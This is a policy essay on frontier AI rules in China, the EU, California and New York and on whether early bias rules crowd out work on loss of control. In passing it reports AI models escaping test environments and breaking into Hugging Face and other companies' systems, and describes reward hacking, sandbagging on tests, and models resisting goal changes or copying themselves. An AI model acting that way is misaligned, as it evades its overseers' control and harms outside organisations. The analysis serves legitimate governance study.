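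Guidance can also become a standard quickly in China. Sheehan and Singer note that within four months TC260 had drafted a plan for turning the first framework into standards. Standards on labelling AI-generated content were among the first to take effect. Labelling is a form of transparency that is easy to check, and companies had already been doing it under the 2022 rule. The committee has found it harder to turn the rest of the framework into tests.

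Later measures still focused mostly on familiar harms. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added AI but created no new duties for developers, and TC260's guidelines on responding to AI emergencies do not explicitly address risks from the most advanced models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. A binding 2026 rule on emotional "AI companions" bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. In *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, Chen reported in July 2026 that the authorities were building a safety benchmark to address risks including data leaks and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). None of these measures appears to include a test for loss of control, which some EU and American rules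 for frontier models name as a risk.

### What companies do beyond the content tests

Chinese companies have also made broader promises. Zhipu AI signed the voluntary safety commitments that developers made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*. The drafters had approached other Chinese firms too, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that their absence did not necessarily mean they were uninterested.

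That December, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a Chinese version that closely mirrors the Seoul text, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The Chinese version, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), covers safety teams, rigorous model testing, data protection, transparency and safety research.

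By signing, the companies showed they were willing to use the language of frontier safety, but their practice has changed more slowly. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, found that the leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as "a compliance obligation" rather than a research priority of their own. Official summaries of the main sessions at the late-2025 World Internet Conference, which has close ties to the CAC, did not address AI safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* concluded that experts, not top political leaders, were driving the discussion of frontier risks there.

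Concordia AI reported more company activity in the autumn of 2026. Zhipu had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had set up a new safety department, and the developer of the Kimi models had curbed their use for offensive hacking. The report also covered DeepSeek's efforts to reduce reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task properly. Addressing the 31 risks did not require any of this work. But reward hacking makes an agent less useful to customers, so DeepSeek had a commercial reason to reduce it. Staged releases and limits on hacking address misuse by people more than loss of control.

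State-backed institutes have probably gone further than most companies. Concordia AI counted more than 40 Chinese AI safety evaluations in its review of 2024, and at least three government-backed institutions had published tests or benchmarks for frontier risks. This resembles the division of labour that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. But an outside institute can test only the models it can access, usually after their release, whereas a developer can look for dangerous behaviour during training.

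### Absorbed effort or missing incentives

Companies have done little about loss of control, perhaps because the content tests used up the time and money they would otherwise have spent on it, or perhaps because they had little reason to work on it anyway.

The Asia Society's finding fits the first explanation, because a company that sees safety as compliance will do whatever the rule requires and then stop. Compliance also takes ongoing work. TC260's document recommends updating the list of banned keywords weekly and the test questions monthly, and requires companies to employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. Companies also have to organise a new assessment after each important update to a model. At a small developer, the people who do this work may well be the only ones who could have studied deception.

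The tests seem to require little staff time for a large developer. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each answer, checking 1,000 answers takes about 33 hours. Filtering the training data and monitoring users take more work, but the people who do that work usually couldn't design an experiment on deceptive behaviour, so reassigning them would do little to address that neglected risk.

Research on the risks omitted from the content rule grew as the rule was introduced, which also counts against simple crowding out. Concordia AI collected safety papers with substantial Chinese authorship from April 2023 to May 2024, a period that includes both the interim measures and TC260-003. It found that evaluations increasingly went beyond toxicity, bias and content to cover power-seeking by AI systems and chemical and biological misuse. However, the papers include academic work, and universities seldom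 have a chatbot to register, so companies could still have neglected these risks.

There is a stronger case that companies lacked incentives. No binding rule rewarded a company for testing whether its model deceived its developers. American export controls also left companies short of advanced chips, and the Asia Society reports that one effect was that staff spent time adapting models to Chinese chips. Several people at the conference argued that the export controls could undermine safety. If the government had dropped the content tests, a company in this position would more likely have used the freed engineers to improve its models than to study loss of control.

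The content tests may also have helped with some of the omitted risks. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that first-quarter results from its risk-monitoring platform showed safeguards against misuse improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. That is roughly what we would expect if refusal skills carry over to other topics. A developer that has trained its model to refuse questions about separatism can use much the same methods for questions about nerve gas, but those methods don't help much with an agent that ignores an instruction to stop. In the two-task model, γ would then be negative for misuse and close to zero for loss of control. However, without a comparison between Chinese and foreign developers, nobody can say how much the content rule contributed to the trend.

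The exemption in the interim measures could help distinguish the two explanations. Companies that develop models without offering them to the public do not have to register. If they spent a larger share of their safety budgets on autonomy and deception than similar companies with public chatbots, that would be evidence that the tests draw effort away from those risks. No one appears to have made this comparison, which would require companies to disclose budgets they now keep private.

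The wording of the standard is a better candidate for lock-in than the companies' budgets. TC260 broadened its guidance every year, but the national standard lists the same 31 risks as the February 2024 document and omits that document's one sentence on deception. The list has stayed the same for less than three years, a short time compared with the reactor cooling rule. TC260 listed agent safety among its priorities for 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, and a 90-page report from a major standards body described 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that the government is turning its principles into rules for agents that would leave decisions to the user.

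The registration system would make such rules enforceable. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) makes this point in its title. Mythos is an Anthropic model that the Chinese authorities regard as a security risk. Officials could make a test for dangerous capabilities a condition of registration without building a new institution. But adding questions to the bank would not be enough, because the existing tests assess only a model's answers. To find out whether an agent would exceed its instructions, a tester has to give it tools and a task and watch what it does.

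## Frontier AI rules that name loss of control

Three Western rules cover loss of control, the risk that China's content tests leave out: the EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, with the code of practice that explains it; California's SB 53; and New York's RAISE Act. All three target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Legislators wrote them after the early rules on bias and transparency, so they are the strongest evidence that those rules did not settle what counts as AI safety.

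### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by use, which worked badly for general-purpose models because thousands of products can run on the same model. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that several groups pointed out this gap in a public consultation in August 2021, four months after the proposal. One was his employer, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology.

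In November 2021, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of national governments, suggested treating these models separately. France took over the chair in 2022 and worked on the idea. Late that year, around the time ChatGPT appeared, the member states agreed on some duties for providers. The Parliament proposed tiered duties in June 2023, and negotiators settled the final version that December.

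Uuk helped shape these provisions and has reason to present them as a success, but the dates alone are evidence against lock-in. Legislators took less than three years to extend the law from uses of AI to the models themselves, while companies like Workday were already preparing for the high-risk duties. Nobody had to undo that preparation, because legislators put the new duties in a separate chapter and kept the high-risk design. American regulators had done much the same after Three Mile Island, making most of their corrections outside the old cooling rule.

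The chapter sets two levels of duties. Every provider must document its model, inform the developers who build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The duties are lighter for most open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by attacking them as a hostile user might, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

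By 2024, a single paragraph of the Act's recitals gave examples of systemic risk that included problems of control, models that copy themselves, help with biological weapons, and harmful bias.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The Act leaves the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which stands in for the missing harmonised standards. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, nearly a thousand stakeholders took part, and the result appeared on 10 July 2025. One of the chairs was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has long warned about loss of control. The safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, lists four risks that a signatory must always assess:

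- **Weapons:** the model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents more likely or more severe.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

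Bias is not one of the four risks that every signatory has to assess. It is listed with privacy, the environment and the concentration of power as an example of other risks that a signatory should consider. A signatory may conclude that one of these is not a systemic risk of its model, but it has to assess loss of control regardless. This ranks loss of control above bias, which is the opposite of what the lock-in claim predicts.

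Samwald and colleagues trace loss of control to several possible causes, including a model that resists changes to its goals, seeks power, copies itself or deceives people. Their definition of deception includes sandbagging, in which a model notices it is being tested and deliberately does badly. The draft standards for high-risk systems left providers to think of this risk almost entirely on their own. The Code requires signatories to use testing methods that keep the chance of sandbagging as low as possible, but it doesn't require those methods to succeed, and even the best available ones may fail.

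The process runs roughly as follows.

1. The signatory writes a safety framework. For each of the four risks, it sets measurable tiers of capability and describes the safeguards that each tier calls for.
2. Before release, it works out scenarios in which the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Qualified outside evaluators must test the model as well, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the company has looked for such evaluators and found none.
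3. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. If it isn't, the company has to add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back before going further.
4. By the time of release, it sends the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, a report that justifies the decision. The report includes the test results and at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report every six months.

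The first step is weak because the company chooses its own tiers and must define them by what a model can do, while considering the model's tendencies is optional. A capability test may show that a model could copy itself to another computer, but not whether it would. This matters less for weapons, since there are always people who would use the capability. For loss of control, the model's tendencies matter as much as its capabilities and are harder to measure. So the two-task problem can recur within a single named risk.

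Incident reporting is broader than under the high-risk rules. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including one in which the model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of secure storage. Near misses do not need a separate report, but the company may have to reassess its framework and update its model report after one. A similar duty might have prompted action on the warning from the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

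### Signatories and the first inquiries

More than twenty companies have signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, which covers loss of control, and has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Its choice is hard to reconcile with the idea that transparency is the easy, familiar risk that companies prefer to work on.

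The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that year it held what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues with providers, which remain its preferred tool. It can now also demand information and access to models, require safeguards, order a model off the market, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after gaining these powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, describes the supervision before August 2026 as very cooperative.

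Loss-of-control incidents occurred before the dialogues could address them. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had attacked three outside organisations during testing, and in September Google reported that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, adds that OpenAI had failed to file a report the Act required on an earlier escape, in May, involving the software platform RubyGems.

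Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were under investigation. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests to the companies covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). As of 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal proceedings could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

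The Commission has also pressed providers on transparency when they had not published summaries of their training data, but the first big cases under this chapter are about containing autonomous agents. A regulator whose idea of risk was fixed in 2021 would be unlikely to start with those cases.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption includes testing. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act, like a product law, is built around the moment when a company puts something on the market, which makes it hard to interpret how it applies to unreleased models. The Commission, however, says that providers must assess loss of control from the start of a model's large training run until its retirement. If the lawyers are right, the Act defines harm broadly but does not apply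 to some of the most important cases. The nuclear cooling rule had a comparable gap, since it counted a loss of coolant only if a pipe had broken.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office has 145 people, 38 of them in the AI safety team, according to a Commission official. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants strong enforcement, suggested starting with cyber risks but warned that the lack of a visible "warning shot" was no reason to ignore loss of control. Her interview appeared days after the Hugging Face incident became public, and many people would count that incident as a warning shot.

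### California and New York

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, in September 2025. He had vetoed a stricter one the year before. Since 1 January 2026, the law has applied to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by its cause. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways:

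- It gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

The second and third of these are about autonomy and loss of control. Bias and transparency to consumers do not appear at all.

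California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and their frameworks must address the risk that these models evade oversight. The law thus directly covers internal use, which EU lawyers are still arguing about. It also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a violation.

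In California, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Most kinds of incident on the list require someone to have been hurt. The exception is when a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so whether a similar one had to be reported would depend on whether the model had deceived its developer. Under the European code, the cyberattack itself would have to be reported if it was serious.

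New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it to follow SB 53 more closely. The amended law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same way as SB 53. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

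New York City passed the bias-audit law four years before the state passed the RAISE Act. The same industry can evidently face a narrow rule and a very different one in the same place, but the two laws cover hardly any of the same companies. A vendor of video interviews has no duties under the RAISE Act, so the newer law does nothing to broaden that vendor's idea of risk.

The federal government has only voluntary commitments, which leading companies made in an accord they signed with President Trump in September 2026. Six of the companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord adds outside checking, which SB 53 mostly lacks, but what the auditors look for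 will depend on those standards.

### The companies' lists came first

These legislators could all draw on safety policies that AI companies had already written. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, which tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, including the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At the Seoul summit that same month, 16 companies promised governments that they would write such documents.

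In 2023 there was no rule on catastrophic risk for companies to follow. Governments were discussing one, and the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit that autumn. The companies prepared for rules that did not yet exist. It seems fair to call this anticipatory compliance in reverse, because the people who later wrote the rules adopted what the companies had prepared.

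| Risk | OpenAI, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2024 | EU Code, 2025 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Biological only | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only without meaningful human oversight |
| Autonomy or loss of control | Model autonomy | Autonomy, and automated AI research | Loss of control | Evading the developer's or user's control |
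| Persuasion or manipulation | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bias | No | No | Only as an example of further risks | No |

OpenAI's four categories from 2023 match the Code's four from 2025 almost one for one. Both the Code and SB 53 also require a document called a framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and ties safeguards to them, as the companies' own frameworks already did. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, counts weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour as matters of consensus.

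The lists could be similar without copying, since the companies and the drafters had read the same research and some of the researchers had advised both. But the requirement to write a "framework" is hard to explain without the companies' example.

This fits Edelman's account of law better than anything else in the AI cases. Regulators faced a vague problem, found that companies already had a practice, and made that practice the legal requirement. Judging by her examples, such a process should weaken the law, but here it brought loss of control into the law, because people who worried about it had written the companies' documents. What an early definition locks in depends on who writes it, and in 2023 the people writing safety policies at the leading laboratories worried more about AI autonomy than most legislators did.

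It also let companies influence how the law works. They supplied much of the list, and they decide where the thresholds lie and when a risk is acceptable. Chinese companies gained far less influence by helping to draft the content tests.

### A new list with its own gaps

If companies now build to these rules, they could replace one narrow definition of AI safety with another. Whom the rules cover, how the EU defines systemic risk, and which harms the lists omit all give reason for that worry.

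Computing power decides who has to look for the risks. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed for training at

6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold. Twice as much data takes it to 1.8 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU's line and far below California's. To pass California's as well, the developer would need something like 600 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens.

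A computing threshold is easy to check before a model exists, and it spares small companies. But it is a poor proxy for danger, and it gets worse as developers learn to do more with less computing. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, point out that efficiency gains and reinforcement learning had challenged the EU's threshold even before the EU properly put it to use. They fear it will miss small systems embedded deep in critical infrastructure and catch large models that hardly anyone relies on. The EU's threshold is only a presumption, and the Commission can use other criteria to designate a model that needed less computing. California's threshold is fixed, though it includes the computing used for later training.

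Another problem with the European definition is that a model could drop out of it merely because a better one has appeared, even if the older model is as dangerous as before. Systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. This keeps the definition up to date without amendment, but models can quickly fall behind. In July 2025 the Code's chairs gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of the most advanced models, in a statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. By late 2026 it was far behind. The computing threshold presumably keeps such models covered for now, but a future regulator who raised it would have to decide whether the dangers of older models still count as systemic risks.

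Hacker and colleagues object to the whole approach, questioning why large-scale discrimination, manipulation or false output should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. Researchers who study financial crises attribute systemic risk to interactions between institutions, because many small failures can together bring down a system whose parts all looked safe. By analogy, a moderately capable model used by hundreds of employers, lenders and websites could spread the same bias through all of them. Hacker and colleagues think the EU's older law on large online platforms handles this better because it uses reach (45 million monthly users) as its threshold and names broad categories of harm.

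Their complaint is the reverse of the original claim. They fear that the EU has defined systemic risk around frontier capabilities and left out discrimination at scale. The Code partly addresses this concern because it lists discrimination and interactions between AI systems as things for companies to consider, but it requires tiers only for the four main risks.

The rules may describe even loss of control too narrowly. Chin distinguishes a sudden loss of control from a gradual one and observes that companies build their tests around the sudden kind. In the gradual kind, people might hand over one decision after another to AI systems until they could not realistically take them back, even if each model involved had a working off switch. The Code's wording concerns whether people can still direct, modify or shut down "a model", and SB 53's concerns a single incident, so neither fits this danger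 well. Gradual loss of control is also harder to test for, which may be why the companies' lists omitted it.

### Frameworks after the rules

Companies kept changing their lists of risks after drafters had drawn on them. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, when drafts of the Code already included harmful manipulation, and said it would address the subject through its other policies. It still signed the Code, which obliged it to assess a risk it had just dropped from its main framework. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared. At least one other developer's framework, from August 2025, uses the Code's four risks as its main categories.

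The timing suggests the rule widened some companies' lists, though Google DeepMind had been studying manipulation for years and might have added it anyway. The effect should be clearest at companies that had left out a risk. Meta's first framework, in February 2025, covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta could decline to sign the European code, but it must comply with SB 53, which classifies a model's escape from control as a catastrophic risk.

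Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. The 2023 version of that policy committed the company to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy, dropping that unilateral commitment and relying more on published risk reports and safety plans. A November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", partly because of this decision, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026).

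Anthropic kept loss of control on its list of risks throughout, but changed what it promised to do about it. A law can preserve such a list for years while the safeguards weaken, and the current rules offer only limited protection against that. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change to its framework, with reasons, within 30 days, but it does not forbid a weaker framework. The Code still allows Anthropic to go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable, but Anthropic writes the criteria for what is acceptable.

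In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a pause was needed so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. Soares reports that a Commission spokesperson, asked about the proposal, said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. The spokesperson may only have been defending a new law, but one would also expect to hear such a remark early on if a definition of safety, this time one that includes loss of control, were starting to become fixed.

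## Whether attention to one AI risk takes attention from another

The last step of the lock-in claim is that companies do less about loss of control because they are busy with bias and transparency. Most research on competition between AI risks starts from the opposite worry. Critics of work on extreme risks fear that it takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the "distraction argument" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Evidence about that argument also bears on lock-in, since both worries assume that people have a roughly fixed amount of attention to divide among AI risks.

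### Inside companies

Companies often use "responsible AI" as an umbrella term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and related concerns. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people in industry who build AI or work on these concerns. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched computer science and other databases, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. The studies date from 2019 to August 2025.

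More than 120 of the 161 report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than developing and releasing products. Teams are short of staff, companies assign engineers to model development first, and product teams set the timetable. An engineer who is unavailable for bias testing is therefore probably working on the product rather than on deception. On this evidence, safety work of any kind competes mainly with product development, not with other safety work for a shared budget, as the lock-in claim assumes.

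An expected rule can change the size of the safety budget as well as how it is divided. Staff who want resources tell their managers that regulation is coming, and Deng and colleagues describe this as a powerful way to get them, even with laws such as the EU AI Act that were not yet fully in force. Companies responded to the prospect of regulation by writing internal policies, creating specialist roles and paying for governance work. Anticipatory compliance could therefore add staff instead of reassigning existing ones.

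The new people may not work on unlisted risks. The AI ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed could get products changed by appealing to regulation or product quality. Those arguments were not enough for wider concerns, and the staff found it hard to explain speculative harms to product teams. They would presumably have had the same difficulty with a warning about loss of control. Even so, compliance can fail to bring attention to a risk without taking attention away from it.

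Compliance work can also make other work easier, because adding a question about another harm to an existing review takes little extra work. Ahlawat and colleagues cite earlier research on "piggybacking", in which ethics staff add their own checklist to a review the company already runs, such as its privacy review.

Privacy is also the best available example of how a rule about one harm affects attention over several years. The EU's data protection law has applied since 2018. In the reviewed studies from 2019 to 2022, privacy was the main concern that practitioners raised, and many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. Privacy also ranked first in all four surveys that compared how practitioners prioritised different concerns. So far, this evidence is consistent with the lock-in claim.

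By 2023, however, studies found much more awareness of the other concerns, and many companies had replaced improvised fairness tests with established procedures. Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, found they had noticed a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Attention to fairness grew even though the law had addressed privacy first. These interviews can't show whether it would have grown sooner without the privacy law.

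Deng and colleagues warn that the new roles, committees and documents may become the symbolic compliance that Edelman and Waldman described, and they already see signs of it. In finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws apply, companies tended to list fairness testing as a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

The review is limited as evidence about lock-in. It relies mostly on people's own accounts of where resources went, since two-thirds of the studies used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. Most of the studies concern older predictive systems, with little on generative AI. Deng and colleagues, five of whom work at Microsoft Research, call for research inside frontier laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where any trade-off with attention to loss of control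 would be easiest to see.

A smaller set of interviews suggests that compliance had not absorbed much effort by then. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK. Six said their companies lacked the time or resources to test for bias and reduce it, and five were confused about how the AI Act would affect them. The interviewees worked in fields such as data analytics, IT security and marketing, so they may not have known about all of their companies' testing.

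### Fairness and alignment research

Nobody appears to have published how many people at a frontier developer work on complying with bias and transparency rules, how many work on loss of control, and how many do both. The nearest substitute is data on who writes research papers together. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords in the papers to classify each author under safety or ethics. Safety covers robustness, alignment and extreme risks, while ethics covers fairness, accountability and transparency. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations linked people in the same category. If developers' staff are divided in a similar way, a rule that creates more fairness work should not take many people away from alignment.

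In the same data, the fields overlap more than that percentage suggests. About half of the authors with at least two papers had keywords from both fields in their work, so many researchers could probably move between them. But 5 percent of the papers provided more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, so a method developed in one has few routes into the other. This separation may limit how much the fields help each other as well as how much they compete for attention. Conference authors also poorly represent compliance officers, most of whom never publish a research paper.

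Research on both AI safety and AI ethics has grown. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers, defined narrowly as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of all papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 but stayed at roughly 5 to 7 percent of the total, so safety overtook ethics in 2025. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a separate analysis of 692 papers on AI bias, found 53 from 2021, 145 from 2023 and 156 from 2025, so growth almost stopped after 2023.

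Safety research's share rose from 1.5 percent in 2023, when New York's bias audits began, to 4.0 percent in 2024, when the EU published the AI Act. This is evidence against a strong version of the lock-in claim, that early rules on bias drew researchers away from alignment and slowed safety research. A weaker version, that the share would have risen more without those rules, could still be true, because safety research was becoming more valuable as language models improved and spread.

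The two-task model shows how such a trend can mislead. Let *a* be effort on fairness and *b* effort on alignment, and let them compete at γ = 0.5. Suppose that a rule adds a reward of *r* = 0.5 for fairness while the return on alignment rises by *s* = 0.5 for unrelated reasons. Effort on each then goes from 0.67 to 1.00, and an observer would see two healthy fields. Without the rule, effort on alignment would have reached 1.33. In general, the change in *b* is

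Δb = (s − γr) / (1 − γ²)

so *b* grows whenever *s* is larger than γr, even if the rule is holding it back. Paper counts give a rough idea of the change in *b* but say nothing about *s*, and γ cannot be worked out without it.

Safety research can also grow without more work on loss of control. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72 percent of Silva's 2,182 safety papers. Only 28 papers are mainly about keeping untrusted models under control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. That count is probably too low, because each paper has only one main topic, and a paper that uses interpretability to look for deception may count as interpretability. Developers also publish some of their research only on their own websites.

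Even so, the small number has a likely cause unrelated to bias rules. Nearly 94 percent of the safety papers rely on automated metrics, so researchers seem to prefer questions that a computer can score. Casper and colleagues made a similar complaint about AI research in general. The safety papers also neglect race, which only eight of the 2,182 mention. Silva is mainly concerned that the growth of AI safety has pushed racial harm aside.

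Companies' published research has moved away from bias. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and by the end only the universities were addressing ethics and bias. This is the opposite of what the lock-in claim predicts, and it happened at the companies where lock-in would matter most.

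Strauss and colleagues attribute the shift to business incentives. That is plausible, because a model that follows instructions is easier to sell, but it also means that much of this alignment work may have little to do with loss of control. Papers are also an imperfect measure of effort. Companies have been keeping more of their findings private, and some of the bias testing may have passed to compliance teams, which have little reason to publish. These data can't distinguish a company that moved its bias work to such a team from one that stopped doing it.

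There is less evidence on funding. In August 2023, a few months after warnings that AI could cause human extinction were widely reported, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a three-year grant of $1.33 million. Its 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years. One funder's grants can't establish a trend, but they do not suggest that alarm about extinction had made money for work on bias harder to get.

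### Public concern

Lock-in could also work through public opinion. If stories about biased software left people less worried about loss of control, legislators would have less reason to widen the rules. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the opposite effect, whether stories about existential risk make people less worried about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

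Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the average ratings compared with the control group.

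| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

(An asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant after adjustment for the number of hypotheses.)

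The headlines made people more worried about existential harm without consistently making them less worried about immediate harm. The fall of 0.42 in May is the best evidence for distraction, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, with an adjusted P-value of 0.051, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, so a few striking results were likely to appear by chance.

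This finding may not carry over to lock-in. Participants were already more convinced that AI would cause immediate harm than existential harm, and a firmly held concern may be harder to displace than a weak one. Stories about bias could therefore reduce worry about loss of control even though stories about extinction do not reduce worry about bias. The published article reports regression results only for the existential-risk headlines, but the experiments also included a group that read only about immediate harms, and the data are public, so someone could test this.

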